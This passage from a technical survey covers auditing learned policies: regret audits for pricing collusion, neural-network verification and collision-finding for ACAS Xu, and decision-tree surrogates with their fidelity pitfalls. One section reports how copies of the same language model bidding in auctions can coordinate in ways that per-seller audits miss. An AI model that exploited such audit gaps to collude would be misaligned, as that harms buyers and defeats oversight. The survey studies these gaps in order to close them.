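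The rule $\sigma$ gives the replacement for each price, $\pi_t$ is the seller's distribution of prices in period $t$, and $u_t(p)$ is the profit that price $p$ would have earned given what the rivals charged. A competitive seller has almost no regret, because it already charges close to the best price.

In the two-price game, a seller that always charged High against a rival charging High could have earned 0.0304 more per period by charging Low. This is true in all 64 pairs, so the audit flags them all, including both the pair that always charges High, where nothing deters a price cut, and the pairs in which a cut would start a price war. Hartline and colleagues intend the audit to evaluate only the prices a seller actually charged. For example, if a seller flips a coin to choose between a collusive and a competitive algorithm and happens to run the competitive one, it passes.

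Such an audit needs to estimate what would have happened at prices the seller didn't charge. The 2024 version required sellers to charge every price now and then. The 2025 version drops this requirement and assumes the worst case wherever data are missing. A firm that has never charged Low has no record of demand at that price, so the auditor must allow that every customer might have bought. The firm's regret could then be as high as 0.135 per period, and it fails unless it produces better evidence.

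The auditor also needs to know the seller's costs. In the two-price game the true cost is 1, but if the auditor accepts a cost of 1.08, High becomes the best reply to High and the regret disappears. A longer price list makes High harder to justify with an inflated cost, because the seller could also have undercut its rival slightly. If any price were allowed, the assumed cost would have to be about 1.53 to remove the regret. Hartline and colleagues found the same problem with simulated Q-learning sellers, which had high regret when the auditor knew their costs precisely and low regret when the auditor allowed a wide range. They suggest investigating separately what costs are reasonable in the market.

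Any audit that examines sellers one at a time can also miss collusion. In *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) consider auctions in which the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. If two bidders each draw a bid uniformly between 0 and 1, the seller receives 2/3 on average when the draws are independent, but only 1/2 when the bidders always draw the same number. Each bidder's own bids have the same distribution in both cases, so a test that reads one bidder's record flags these colluders exactly as often as it flags honest bidders, however much data it has. Xu and colleagues show that a regret audit can miss them too.

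The firms can coordinate without exchanging messages, because they may be running the same language model. Xu and colleagues gave 20 models three different prompts each and compared the parts of their bids that public information didn't explain. Those parts had a correlation of 0.053 between copies of the same model and almost none between different models. Comparing pairs of bidders reveals strong coordination in simulations, but it was much less useful on 24 days of real bids from Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network where bidders compete to assemble blocks of transactions. Many honest pairs were so closely correlated that a test with a 5% false-alarm rate needed a correlation threshold between 0.50 and 0.81. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend counting how many independent decision-makers a market has. In the Ethereum data, 40 bidding identities belonged to 23 operators.

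## Proving a property over a continuous state space

Each pricing program in the larger experiment had 225 states, so an auditor could look up all of them. The distance between two aircraft can take any value, and no list holds every value. The audit of the ACAS X collision table checked 649 billion grid points and still needed a separate argument for the states between them. A proof can cover those states too, because it reasons about a whole region at once. The property has the form "for every state in this region, the output satisfies that condition":

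$$\text{for every } x\in X:\quad N(x)\in Y$$

Here $X$ is the region, $N$ is the network that stores the policy, and $Y$ is the set of acceptable outputs. A verification tool usually searches for a counterexample, a state in $X$ for which the output of $N$ lies outside $Y$. If it finds one, the auditor can confirm it by running $N$ on that state. If it shows that none exists, the property holds for all of the infinitely many states in $X$.

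### A network with two units

Many networks consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Take an invented network that sets the speed of a delivery cart. Its only input $x$ is the cart's distance in metres to the right of the centre of its path, negative on the left. It has two units and one output:

$$h_1=\max(0,x),\qquad h_2=\max(0,-x),\qquad \text{speed}=1.5-h_1-h_2$$

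The proof must show that the cart's speed stays above zero for every $x$ between −1 and 1, so that the cart never stops or reverses.

The quickest method passes intervals through the network. Each unit outputs something between 0 and 1, so the speed lies between −0.5 and 1.5, a range too wide to settle whether the property holds. A speed of −0.5 is impossible, because both units would have to output 1, which would require the cart to be a metre to the right and a metre to the left at once. The range includes it because interval bounds ignore the fact that both units take the same input $x$.

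Case-splitting fixes this. If $x$ is zero or more, then $h_1=x$ and $h_2=0$, so the speed is $1.5-x$, which lies between 0.5 and 1.5. If $x$ is below zero, the speed is $1.5+x$, which is also at least 0.5. The two cases cover every position on the path, so together they prove the property. If the property required a speed of at least 0.6, the first case would give a counterexample at $x=1$.

Better bounds can make the split unnecessary. Between −1 and 1, $h_1$ is at most $(x+1)/2$ and $h_2$ is at most $(1-x)/2$. These two lines add up to 1, so $h_1 + h_2$ is at most 1 and the speed is at least 0.5 everywhere. The strongest current tools use straight-line bounds like these and split a region or a unit only where the bounds don't settle the answer.

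### From Reluplex to the 2026 competition

Splitting every unit of a larger network is infeasible, because a network with 300 units has up to $2^{300}$ cases, a number with 91 digits. *Reluplex* (2017), by Guy Katz and four colleagues, avoids most of them by extending the simplex algorithm, a standard method for solving linear inequalities. According to *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), the solver temporarily lets a unit's output be inconsistent with its input, repairs these inconsistencies as it goes, and splits a unit only when necessary.

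Katz and colleagues tested the solver on ten properties of the networks for ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for drones, which advises turns instead of climbs and descents. Its lookup tables exceed 2 gigabytes, too much for older aircraft computers, so its developers trained 45 small networks to approximate them in about 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs and gives one of five pieces of advice: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. One property requires a network to advise a turn if the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. Applying four of the properties to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each makes 186 checks. In 2017, some of these checks took days, and some never finished.

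Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools have now solved all 186 checks, with a limit of 116 seconds per check. They proved 139 and found counterexamples to 47. Seven tools finished the 2025 contest (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*), and thirteen took part in 2026. α,β-CROWN won both years. Two researchers had an AI coding assistant write the 2026 runner-up, Vibecheck, over two months.

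These are some of the winner's results in 2026:

| Networks | Parameters | Region that one property covers | Checks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | A range of encounters, in 5 variables | 186 of 186 |
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000–4,000 | The whole bounded state space, in 2 to 6 variables | 12 of 12 |
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | One photograph with between one and all of its 150,528 pixel values slightly altered | 18 of 18 |
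| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | One small image with every pixel value altered by up to 1/255 | 123 of 200 |

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how useful a proof about it is to an auditor. The proofs for VGG16 cover only inputs close to 18 photographs, while those for the tiny control networks cover every state the system can be in. Language models are even harder to verify. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) examined the next word predicted by GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, in tiny neighbourhoods of single inputs. At one radius it certified 20 of 50 samples, but the certificates are not strict proofs because they rely on a safety multiplier tuned on test cases.

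Verification tools also have bugs. In the 2026 competition, the fourth-placed tool gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Another tool, which received ten penalties elsewhere, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer checks, far more than the winner. The scorers catch a false proof only when another tool finds a counterexample, and the designers of that benchmark had removed nearly all images for which anyone could find one. An auditor who depends on a proof should therefore run a second, independent tool. Ladner and colleagues hope the competition will eventually require proofs that a separate program can check.

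### Single decisions and whole encounters

Even if a tool proves that an ACAS Xu network always advises a turn when an intruder approaches from straight ahead, the turn could still be too late or in the wrong direction, or the network could reverse it a second later. The proven property concerns a single decision, whereas avoiding a collision depends on how the networks and the aircraft behave together in a closed loop.

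Reachability analysis covers the whole control loop. It starts from a region of possible initial states, calculates the region the system could occupy one step later, and repeats. If none of these regions contains a forbidden state, the system is safe for as many steps as the analysis covered. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) sets up such an analysis for ACAS Xu. The intruder can appear at any point 8,000 feet away, both aircraft fly at fixed speeds and the same altitude, and the analysis covers 20 seconds.

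Calculating forwards usually requires making each region of reachable states somewhat too large, because the exact region has an awkward shape. If the enlarged regions avoid the forbidden states, the system is still proven safe, since they contain the true regions. An overlap with the forbidden states doesn't prove that the system is dangerous, because it might come only from the enlargement.

### Working backwards from a collision

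Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove that the 45 networks prevent near mid-air collisions throughout their operating range. They assumed, in the system's favour, that the intruder flies straight, both aircraft keep a constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the drone follows each piece of advice immediately.

The method rounds the relative position, the heading and both speeds to a grid before passing them to the networks. The networks then receive a finite number of different inputs, so the checker can run them on every input instead of reasoning about individual units. This works for a network of any size or type. The aircraft still move continuously, so the method tracks regions of real states and uses rounding only to look up the advice.

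Second, they start from the collisions. A near mid-air collision here means less than 500 feet of horizontal distance with no vertical separation. Bak and Tran cut all such states into pieces:

$$4\times 11\times 12\times 240\times 5\times 2=1{,}267{,}200$$

The factors are 4 squares of relative position, 11 bands of own speed, 12 bands of intruder speed, 240 headings, 5 possibilities for the latest advice, and 2 for relative altitude (the aircraft stay level with each other, or it is changing).

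For each piece, the method calculates exactly where the aircraft must have been one second earlier if the drone was carrying out that advice. It then runs the networks on every rounded state in this earlier region and keeps only the states where they would have given that advice. The advice before that determines which network runs, so the method tries all five possibilities. The remaining states become the new region, and the method goes back another second.

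If the region traced back from a piece becomes empty, no encounter leads to that piece. If the region reaches a distance of more than 60,760 feet, where the system is not yet active, the method has found a complete path from first contact to collision. If the regions for all the pieces become empty, the rounded system is safe, because any collision would have to end in one of the pieces, and the method would have followed its path back.

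The attempt to prove safety for the full range failed, usually in less than a minute. The method found a path to a collision in the rounded system, and when Bak and Tran replayed the same starting state with the original networks and no rounding, the aircraft also collided. In one encounter, the drone is too slow to get out of the way, even though the system advises a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range. In another, an intruder approaches from behind while the drone is already moving out of the intruder's path, and the system turns the drone back into it.

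A third encounter lasts 159 seconds and points to a likely cause. A few seconds before the collision, the advice switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn. At that moment the intruder passes directly behind the drone, and the network's input for the angle to the intruder jumps from −180 to 180 degrees, even though the situation has hardly changed.

Many of the collisions involved a slow drone and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran tried again with the drone's speed limited to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. With a finer grid, the method checked 3.7 million pieces in 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors and proved the rounded system safe. The rounded system is unsafe between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, and repeatedly halving the grid steps led to a collision under the original networks at 964.1 feet per second.

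The proof for fast drones applies to the system with rounding, so it covers only aircraft that fly with the rounding step installed. It also checks for collisions only once a second, although two aircraft at such speeds can cross the 1,000-foot danger zone in less than half a second. Bak and Tran say the method could be extended to cover the moments in between.

### What random simulation found

Bak and Tran ran 1.5 million random encounters with the original networks, under the same assumptions, to see whether ordinary testing would have found the same faults. They repeated this 100 times for each kind of flight.

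| | Level with each other | Changing relative altitude |
|---|---|---|
| Average collisions per 1.5 million runs | 17.07 | 0.07 |
| Highest own speed in any simulated collision (ft/s) | 452.3 | 343.0 |
| Own speed in a collision found by working backwards (ft/s) | 881.6 | 964.1 |

In level flight, about one random encounter in 88,000 ended in a collision, so a large test would reveal the problem. When altitude changed, 100 batches of 1.5 million runs produced seven collisions in total, so at least 93 batches had none. By the rule of three, a tester who ran only one batch and saw no collisions could correctly claim a collision rate below 2 in a million without knowing that the system can fail at 964 feet per second.

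Before this, engineers had measured the networks' risk by simulating 1.5 million encounters drawn from realistic flight data, with sensor noise, and comparing the number of near collisions with and without the system. A system can do well on this measure and still cause collisions that would not have happened without it, as in the encounter where the drone turns back into the intruder's path. The simulations also couldn't separate collisions caused by noisy sensors from those caused by the system itself, whereas any collision the system causes with perfect sensors can't be due to sensor noise.

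Bak and Tran drew their random encounters evenly from the whole operating range, so the 1 in 88,000 rate does not predict the rate in real airspace, where a drone flying at 964 feet per second may be rare.

### Random environments

All these aircraft obey fixed laws of motion, so each encounter either ends in a collision or doesn't. When the environment is random, the useful quantity is the probability that a run violates the property. Probabilistic model checking, which gave the 3.5% for the bridge-repair policy, computes it from the chain $P^{\pi}(s'\mid s)$ that results from fixing the policy. The probability $v(s)$ of ever reaching a forbidden state from state $s$ satisfies

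$$v(s)=\sum_{s'}P^{\pi}(s'\mid s)\,v(s')$$

where $v$ is 1 in forbidden states and 0 in states from which a run can no longer reach one.

Suppose a robot on a walkway reaches its goal 90% of the time and drifts to the edge 10% of the time. From the edge, the policy's action returns it to the walkway with probability 0.8, and otherwise it falls. If $v$ is the probability of eventually falling from a given state, then $v(\text{walkway})=0.1\,v(\text{edge})$ and $v(\text{edge})=0.2+0.8\,v(\text{walkway})$. Solving these gives a 2.2% chance of falling from the walkway and 21.7% from the edge. A thousand test runs from the walkway would estimate the 2.2% to within about 0.9 percentage points, but might include only about 100 visits to the edge.

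Some requirements concern a whole run, such as "if the alarm sounds, the robot eventually returns to base". A single state doesn't show whether the alarm sounded earlier, so *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (Bacchiani, 2026) pairs each state with the part of the requirement still outstanding. The pairs form a larger chain, on which the same kind of calculation gives the exact probability that a run meets the requirement.

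For a continuous system, the auditor has to divide the states into bins and estimate the transition probabilities, so the answer is exact only for the binned model.

### Safety without a time limit

A cruise control has to be safe however long the trip lasts, but an analysis that follows a car for 20 seconds doesn't establish safety after that. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) present VerSAILLE, an approach that obtains proofs without a time limit by turning the closed-loop question into one about single decisions.

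It begins with a control envelope, a rule that lists which actions are safe in each state without choosing among them. Take a car closing in on another that drives at constant speed. If the gap is $p$, the closing speed is $v$ and the strongest braking is $B$, the car needs a gap of $v^2/(2B)$ to avoid a crash. Call a state good if the gap is larger than that. Braking fully is always allowed. Coasting until the next decision, $T$ seconds later, is allowed only if the state will still be good then:

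$$p-vT>\frac{v^2}{2B}$$

A car closing at 10 metres per second and braking at 5 metres per second squared needs 10 metres to brake. It makes one decision a second, so it may coast at a gap of 25 metres, which leaves 15, but not at a gap of 15 metres, which leaves only 5. Every allowed action leads from a good state to another good state, so a car that starts in a good state and always obeys the envelope never crashes.

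The network then only has to choose, in every good state, an action that the envelope allows. This property has the same form as the delivery cart's, and a tool can check it without modeling cars or time. Envelopes contain products such as $v^2$, which standard tools don't accept, so Teuber and colleagues replace the curves with straight-line approximations and then recheck every apparent counterexample exactly.

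They applied this to networks for vertical collision avoidance, using the safe regions that Jeannin and colleagues had proved for ACAS X. There are eight networks, one for each piece of previous advice, with 270 ReLUs each. For intruders in level flight, and leaving aside "clear of conflict" advice, two of the eight are safe for unlimited time. The proofs took about 20 minutes each. The other six each have between 5,259 and 49,428 counterexample regions. In one case, a network advises a descent after telling the pilot to climb, and the aircraft have a near collision six seconds later. When the intruder may also climb or descend, even the two safe networks have counterexamples.

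In another experiment, Teuber and colleagues trained a network to steer an airship in changing wind. The network performed very well on average, but they discovered only through verification that it was provably unsafe in large parts of its state space, because certain unlikely gusts could make it fail.

If there is no ready-made envelope, a second network can learn which states are good. This network, called a safety certificate, must never mark a forbidden state as good, and the policy must never lead from any state marked good to one that is not. The 2026 competition included twelve small certificate networks, and the best tools proved six valid and refuted the other six. Proofs over a full range of states remain limited to small networks, and Teuber and colleagues say they are short of further examples because few existing controllers are safe indefinitely.

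### Clauses that never matter

A policy can satisfy a conditional requirement vacuously, meaning that the condition never arises. Bacchiani gives an example on *FrozenLake*, a grid where the player has to reach a goal without stepping into holes in the ice. The specification adds a third requirement that a player who steps on an activation square must later visit a reset square. Two policies reach the goal in eight moves. One crosses the activation square and then the reset square, while the other avoids the activation square and so satisfies the third requirement vacuously. Both satisfy the full specification with probability 1 and earn the same reward.

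Bacchiani's test asks whether a successful run would still satisfy the specification if resetting were impossible. For the second route it would, so the clause did no work. A vacuity score extends the test to random policies:

$$V(\pi)=1-\Pr\big[\text{the clause mattered}\mid\text{the run satisfied the specification}\big]$$

The first route scores 0 and the second scores 1. A score of 1 can also result from the environment, if no successful route meets the clause's condition, so Bacchiani computes the lowest score that any comparably successful policy could achieve. That lowest score is 0 on this grid, so the policy avoided the clause when it could have fulfilled it.

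Bacchiani proves that weakening a clause, retraining, and comparing the two policies can give a misleading picture of whether the clause influenced training. If some policy satisfies the full specification with certainty, it also satisfies the weaker one, so it is optimal under both rewards. Any difference between the two trained policies may then depend only on which of several equally good policies each run found.

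The second policy's runs never reach the activation square, so they satisfy the clause vacuously and don't test it. An auditor can test it by starting runs on that square and checking whether a reset follows. A property of a network can also hold vacuously, because any claim about every $x$ in $X$ is true if a mistyped limit leaves $X$ empty. The auditor can catch this error by asking the tool for one example of a state in $X$ before asking for the proof.

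### Assumptions, missing specifications and camera images

A proof about a policy depends on a model of the policy's surroundings. Bak and Tran's result for fast drones holds if the intruder flies straight, and Teuber and colleagues' safe networks fail once the intruder is allowed to change altitude. Proofs can also depend on assumptions about the computer. Many tools treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but real hardware rounds every result, so a proof with a very thin margin may not hold on the actual machine.

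A proof also requires someone to specify the property. Clavière and colleagues point out that the expected behaviour of a network usually exists only as a set of example data, which defines the right answer only at individual points. This is one reason they verify the whole system, for which a property such as "the aircraft never come within 500 feet of each other" is easy to state. Collision avoidance and car-following are unusually well suited to proofs because a few numbers describe the state and the disaster can be defined in physical terms.

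No one can write a formula for the set of all camera images that contain a pedestrian, so most proofs about images cover only small changes to the pixels of one photograph. They don't cover images in which the pedestrian stands somewhere else.

One way around this is to put a second network in front of the policy to generate images from a few numbers. In a benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe, the policy steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. The image generator takes the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers for variations in the surroundings, so the combined network has only four inputs, and nine tools solved all 60 checks. These proofs cover every image the generator can produce, but real cameras also produce images it can't. When a policy is too large for any of these tools, an auditor can train a small decision tree to imitate it and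 prove the property for the tree, but the proof then holds only for the tree.

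## Describing a policy with rules or a decision tree

A decision tree is a flowchart of questions about the state, such as "is the player in column 11?", that ends in an action. A small tree takes about a minute to read and often only seconds to verify. Trees are the most common surrogates, but rule lists, short programs and graphs can also serve as surrogates. Any surrogate is evidence about the policy only in states where the two choose the same action.

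Building and using one takes five steps:

1. Collect states, usually by running the policy and logging every state it enters.
2. Record the policy's action in each state. If the policy will always take its most likely action in real use, record that one and not a random draw.
3. Fit a readable model to most of the state-action pairs and set the rest aside.
4. Measure fidelity on the pairs set aside.
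5. Read the model or verify it, then query the policy to confirm whatever turns up.

For a surrogate $g$, a policy $\pi$ and a set $D$ of test states, fidelity is the share of those states in which the two actions match:

$$F_D=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{s\in D}\mathbf{1}\big[g(s)=\pi(s)\big]$$

The same surrogate can score very differently on another set of states, so a fidelity figure means little without a description of $D$.

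### A 99% score on the cliff grid

Suppose a tester runs the cliff-grid policy 1,000 times. In 963 runs the player starts in the usual cell. In the other 37 the player starts in row 2, column 7, just past the arrow that points into the cliff. The log then holds 14,630 states. A standard tree-fitting program that may use only two questions produces this tree:

- In column 11, go down.
- Elsewhere in rows 0 and 1, go right.
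- In all remaining cells, go up.

The tree matches the policy in 14,482 of the logged states, a fidelity of 99.0%, and a fresh set of runs would give about the same score. The table splits the score by region. Filling in its last column takes 37 queries to the policy, because those values can't be obtained from the log.

| Region | Cells | Logged states | Fidelity in the log | Fidelity over all cells |
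|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual route | 15 | 14,482 | 100% | 100% |
| Row 2, columns 7 to 10 | 4 | 148 | 0% | 0% |
| Row 2, columns 1 to 6 | 6 | 0 | unknown | 0% |
| Row 0 | 12 | 0 | unknown | 100% |

The tree never sends the player into the cliff from any cell, and it is short enough to prove this by hand. The policy still sends the player into the cliff from the six cells in the third row of the table, and it disagrees with the tree in all six. An auditor who concluded from the proof and the 99% fidelity that the policy was also safe would be wrong.

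The overall score is an average of the regions' scores, weighted by each region's share $w_k$ of the test states. An overall fidelity of $F$ therefore guarantees only

$$F_k\ \ge\ 1-\frac{1-F}{w_k}$$

in region $k$. At 99% overall, a region with 5% of the test states could be as low as 80%, and a region with 1% or less could be at zero.

For each region, a fidelity report should give the number of test states and the score, or "unknown" if there were no test states. The audit criterion should determine the regions. States near a hazard, states that training rarely visited and states that only a disturbance can produce should each have a separate row. An auditor who can query the policy can create states for the empty rows and compare the policy with its rules or tree there.

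### How VIPER collects and weights states

Logging only the policy's own runs is a bigger problem if the surrogate tree ever has to act. The tree will eventually make a mistake that the policy wouldn't have made and enter a state unlike any in the log. Its next action is then a guess, and a bad guess takes it further from the logged states. A tree with a 2% chance of error at each step has only a 13% chance of getting through 100 steps without an error.

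The DAgger (dataset aggregation) algorithm fixes this. It runs the current tree, records the action the original policy would take in every state the tree reached, and fits a new tree to all the data collected so far. The data then include the states that the tree's own mistakes lead to.

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) extended DAgger in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*. Their algorithm, VIPER, also uses the cost of a mistake, which it measures as the gap between the policy's own action and the worst available one:

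$$c(s)=V(s)-\min_a Q(s,a)$$

$V(s)$ is the Q-value of the policy's own action. In row 2, column 7 of the cliff grid, with $\gamma=1$, the policy goes right, which has a Q-value of −5. The worst move is left, towards the bad arrow, with a Q-value of −116, so the difference is 111. In row 0, column 7, the two values are −7 and −9, so the difference is 2. In each round, VIPER draws a training set from the collected pairs, with probabilities proportional to these differences, and fits a tree to it. At the end it keeps the tree that does best in validation.

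Bastani and colleagues use a corridor example to show why counting disagreements with the original policy is a poor way to choose a tree. In one version, the best policy walks left and steps down just before the end, which earns 30, while reaching the far right end earns 29.5. A surrogate that always goes left disagrees with the best policy in only one state but earns nothing, whereas one that always goes right earns 29.5 despite disagreeing almost everywhere.

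The costs come from the same reward used to train the policy, so the tree may be least accurate in states where the policy causes harm that the reward doesn't measure.

These are the trees that VIPER extracted for four tasks:

| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's score | Network's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole (balancing a pole on a cart) | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Toy Pong (a wall replaces the opponent) | 31 | 250 | 250 |
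| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Half-cheetah (a simulated running robot) | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

The first three scores are the maximum possible. The cart-pole tree tests one condition. For Atari Pong, DAgger without the weights needed a tree of 7,967 nodes to reach the same score. The Pong tree takes seven numbers as input, such as the ball's position and speed, while the network it imitates takes screen images.

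Small trees are quick to verify. Bastani and colleagues took under three seconds per state to compute how far a Pong state can change before the tree's action changes. Reluplex, run on a network for the same task, took 12 to 649 seconds for four of the five states and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

For toy Pong, a solver checked whether the tree ever misses the ball. The tree had played perfectly in testing, but the solver found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle oscillates and can miss. Adding one question to the top of the tree fixed this, and so did lengthening the paddle from 8 units to 9. With either change, the solver proved in about five seconds that the tree never loses.

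The original network did not have this fault, though Bastani and colleagues say they can't tell whether it has others. Someone auditing the network through this tree would first have reported a fault that the network doesn't have. After the repair, they would have reported a guarantee that nobody had established for the network.

Similarly, in cart-pole, the tree and the network both had perfect scores, but neither was stable, meaning guaranteed to bring the pole to rest upright. The score only requires that the pole doesn't fall.

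*Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that a tree extracted from a network performs poorly whenever it approximates the network poorly, and trains a tree policy directly instead.

### Rule lists, programs and graphs

An auditor can judge a list of rules one rule at a time. In *Boolean Decision Rules for Reinforcement Learning Policy Summarisation*, McCarthy, Nair and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to reach a goal across a 5-by-5 grid without stepping in lava. The agent succeeded in 97% of runs. They logged 1,500 runs, described each state by the contents of six nearby squares, and fitted rules that predict the agent's next action.

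The rule "if there is lava ahead, turn" matched the agent's action 99% of the time, while "if there is a wall ahead, turn" matched only 58% of the time. The agent can only turn or go forward, so in the other 42% of cases it walked into the wall. The pooled accuracy of the turning rules was 80%, which hides this difference. Exceptions to a sensible rule are good states to check, since in the 1% of cases where the lava rule failed, the agent stepped into the lava.

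Programs can express relations between objects, such as "another car is in the same lane". Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, used a method that searches for the shortest logic program consistent with a set of logged states and actions. They applied it to two robots that fetch requested shelves in a simulated warehouse. Under one learned rule, a robot goes forward if it is carrying nothing and a requested shelf is at most one cell to the north.

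The measure of fit is the activation rate, which is how often the rules prescribe an action when the agent takes it. It peaked at almost 30%, so the rules don't account for at least 70% of what the robots did. The rules for loading a shelf did best, and their rate stayed fairly high in larger warehouses, where the rates for other actions fell. The measure ignores cases where a rule prescribes an action and the agent does something else, so a rule that prescribed an action in every state would score 100% for that action. An auditor should count those cases too.

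A tree or rule covers a single decision. The graphs that Topin and Veloso (2019) propose in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* also show what is likely to happen next. Each node is a group of states that the policy treats alike, with the action it takes there. Each arrow gives the probability of moving to another group, so a reader can spot loops, such as a robot that keeps picking up and putting down the same box.

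Their algorithm first groups logged transitions by action. It then splits the groups along yes-or-no features, always choosing the feature with the greatest importance

$$I_f=(q_1-q_0)\sqrt{p_0\,p_1}$$

in absolute value. Here $q_1$ and $q_0$ are the average estimated values of the states with and without the feature, and $p_1$ and $p_0$ are their shares of the group. If a fifth of the states in a group involve carrying a box, with an average value of 8 against 3 for the rest, the importance is 5 × √0.16 = 2. Splitting stops when every importance is below a threshold. The graph assumes that the next group depends only on the current one, which is an approximation, so an auditor should compare its longer predictions with real runs.

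Grouping states by action can also produce groups that make no sense on a map. Luss, Dhurandhar and Liu (2022) show this in *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* with a grid of four rooms, where VIPER's groups are scattered across all four. When they instead grouped states by how the policy moves between them, the groups matched the rooms.

Policies that take images as input need an extra step, because a rule that tests a single pixel explains little. Qian, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, compress Atari screens into 16 numbers and compute SHAP values, which divide the credit for an output among the inputs. They sort the states into clusters by these values, one cluster per action, and find a point on the boundary between each pair of clusters. They then convert these points back into states,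 run the policy on them and fit a tree or a regression to its outputs.

Ms. Pac-Man has nine actions, so there are 36 pairs of actions and 36 boundary points. Qian and colleagues report that the surrogates play competitively, but 36 is few states for describing a whole policy. The trees are also hard to read. One node tests whether feature 12 is at most 14,173.283, and nobody has worked out what feature 12 stands for.

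### Similar rules, different behaviour

Veronese and colleagues found that the wording of the two warehouse robots' rules stayed about as different throughout training, while the actions the rules prescribed mostly became more alike. Liu (2026), in *Auditability Is Not One Property*, found the opposite, with policies that had similar rules but behaved differently.

Liu trained eight policies on CartPole and eight on Acrobot, in which a two-part arm has to swing itself upwards. Within each task, the policies differed only in their random starting points. Liu divided each state variable into four bins, which gave 256 cells for CartPole's four variables and 4,096 for Acrobot's six. A cell got a rule if one action had occurred there at least eight times in training and made up at least 70% of the actions taken there. A policy's rules form its rule bank.

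Liu divides auditability into six tests and argues against averaging them into one score:

| Test | What it checks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trace integrity | Replaying the logged actions reproduces the log exactly | Passed in both tasks |
| Lossless coding | The compressed log decodes to the original | Passed in both tasks |
| Rule coverage | How often a state has a rule | 48% of test steps on CartPole |
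| Behavioural agreement | How often two policies choose the same action in fresh states | 51.4% for one CartPole pair |
| Composition quality | How well a policy merged from all eight rule banks performs | 206 on CartPole, against 500 for the best single policies |
| Value-model reliability | Whether Q-values fitted to the logs are good enough to choose actions | Failed in both tasks |

Liu measures the overlap of two rule banks by the Jaccard index, the number of rules they share divided by the number that appear in either. On CartPole, the index averaged 0.56 over all 28 pairs. For one pair, with an overlap of 0.58, the banks prescribed the same action in all 77 cells that both covered. Yet the two policies chose the same action in only 51.4% of 10,000 fresh states, compared with the 51.3% that always guessing the more common action would have scored.

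Each policy's own runs supplied half of the fresh states, and in its own half each policy pushed the cart left and right about equally often. In the other policy's half, each pushed in one direction almost every time (5,000 out of 5,000 for one policy and 4,994 for the other). The two policies probably balance the pole in different positions, like the humanoid robots that fell when another agent took over.

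The bins are also coarse, so two policies can share a rule for a cell and still differ in most of the states inside it. Another possible cause is that the rules came from actions drawn at random during training, while the comparison used each policy's most likely action. When Liu rebuilt the rules for Acrobot from the most likely actions, the merged policy's score rose from −443 to −142, where −500 is the worst possible.

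Together, the eight banks covered 193 of CartPole's 256 cells but only 608 of Acrobot's 4,096. Someone reading the Acrobot rules would learn nothing about the other 85% of the cells, although the arm may never reach some of them.

This single-author study covers two small benchmark tasks, and its agreement figure comes from one pair of policies in one of them. One policy in the pair had the maximum score of 500 and the other had 131, the lowest of the eight, so two good policies might agree more often. This one counterexample shows that overlapping rules do not guarantee similar behaviour, but the study can't show how common such cases are, and its percentages don't carry over to larger policies.

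### From the tree back to the network

Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, tried to apply results about decision trees to the networks the trees imitate. In their task, five drones exchange messages while looking for three targets on a 20-by-20 grid. The trees have about 1,800 internal nodes per drone. Their fidelity was 78.2% with raw observations alone, and adding hand-designed features, such as the distance to the nearest target, raised it to 97.9%. In model checking, the trees met 16 of 18 requirements, including a 1% limit on the probability of a collision per run, which was 0.3% for the trees.

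Farooq and Iqbal give a worst-case bound on the same probability for the networks:

$$p_{\text{network}}\le p_{\text{tree}}+H\,(1-F)$$

With $H=200$ steps and 2.1% disagreement, the bound is 4.2, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. To guarantee a collision rate below 1%, the fidelity would have to be about 99.9965%.

They therefore simulated the networks as well. The networks had a collision rate of 0.2%, and all three safety figures compared were within 0.6 percentage points of those for the trees. The networks found all three targets in 48.2% of runs, compared with 43.8% for the trees. The evidence that the networks are safe is thus an ordinary average over random starting positions. Farooq and Iqbal warn that other starts, such as drones bunched together, could give different results.

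Crowded states, with at least three other drones in range, account for 68% of the disagreements between the trees and the networks. Near-collision states, within two cells of another drone, account for only 7% of the disagreements, or about 0.15% of all test states. This small share doesn't establish that fidelity is high near collisions, because fidelity also depends on how common those states are. If they make up 10% of the test set, fidelity there is about 98.5%, and if they make up 1%, it is about 85%.

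### When to deploy the surrogate

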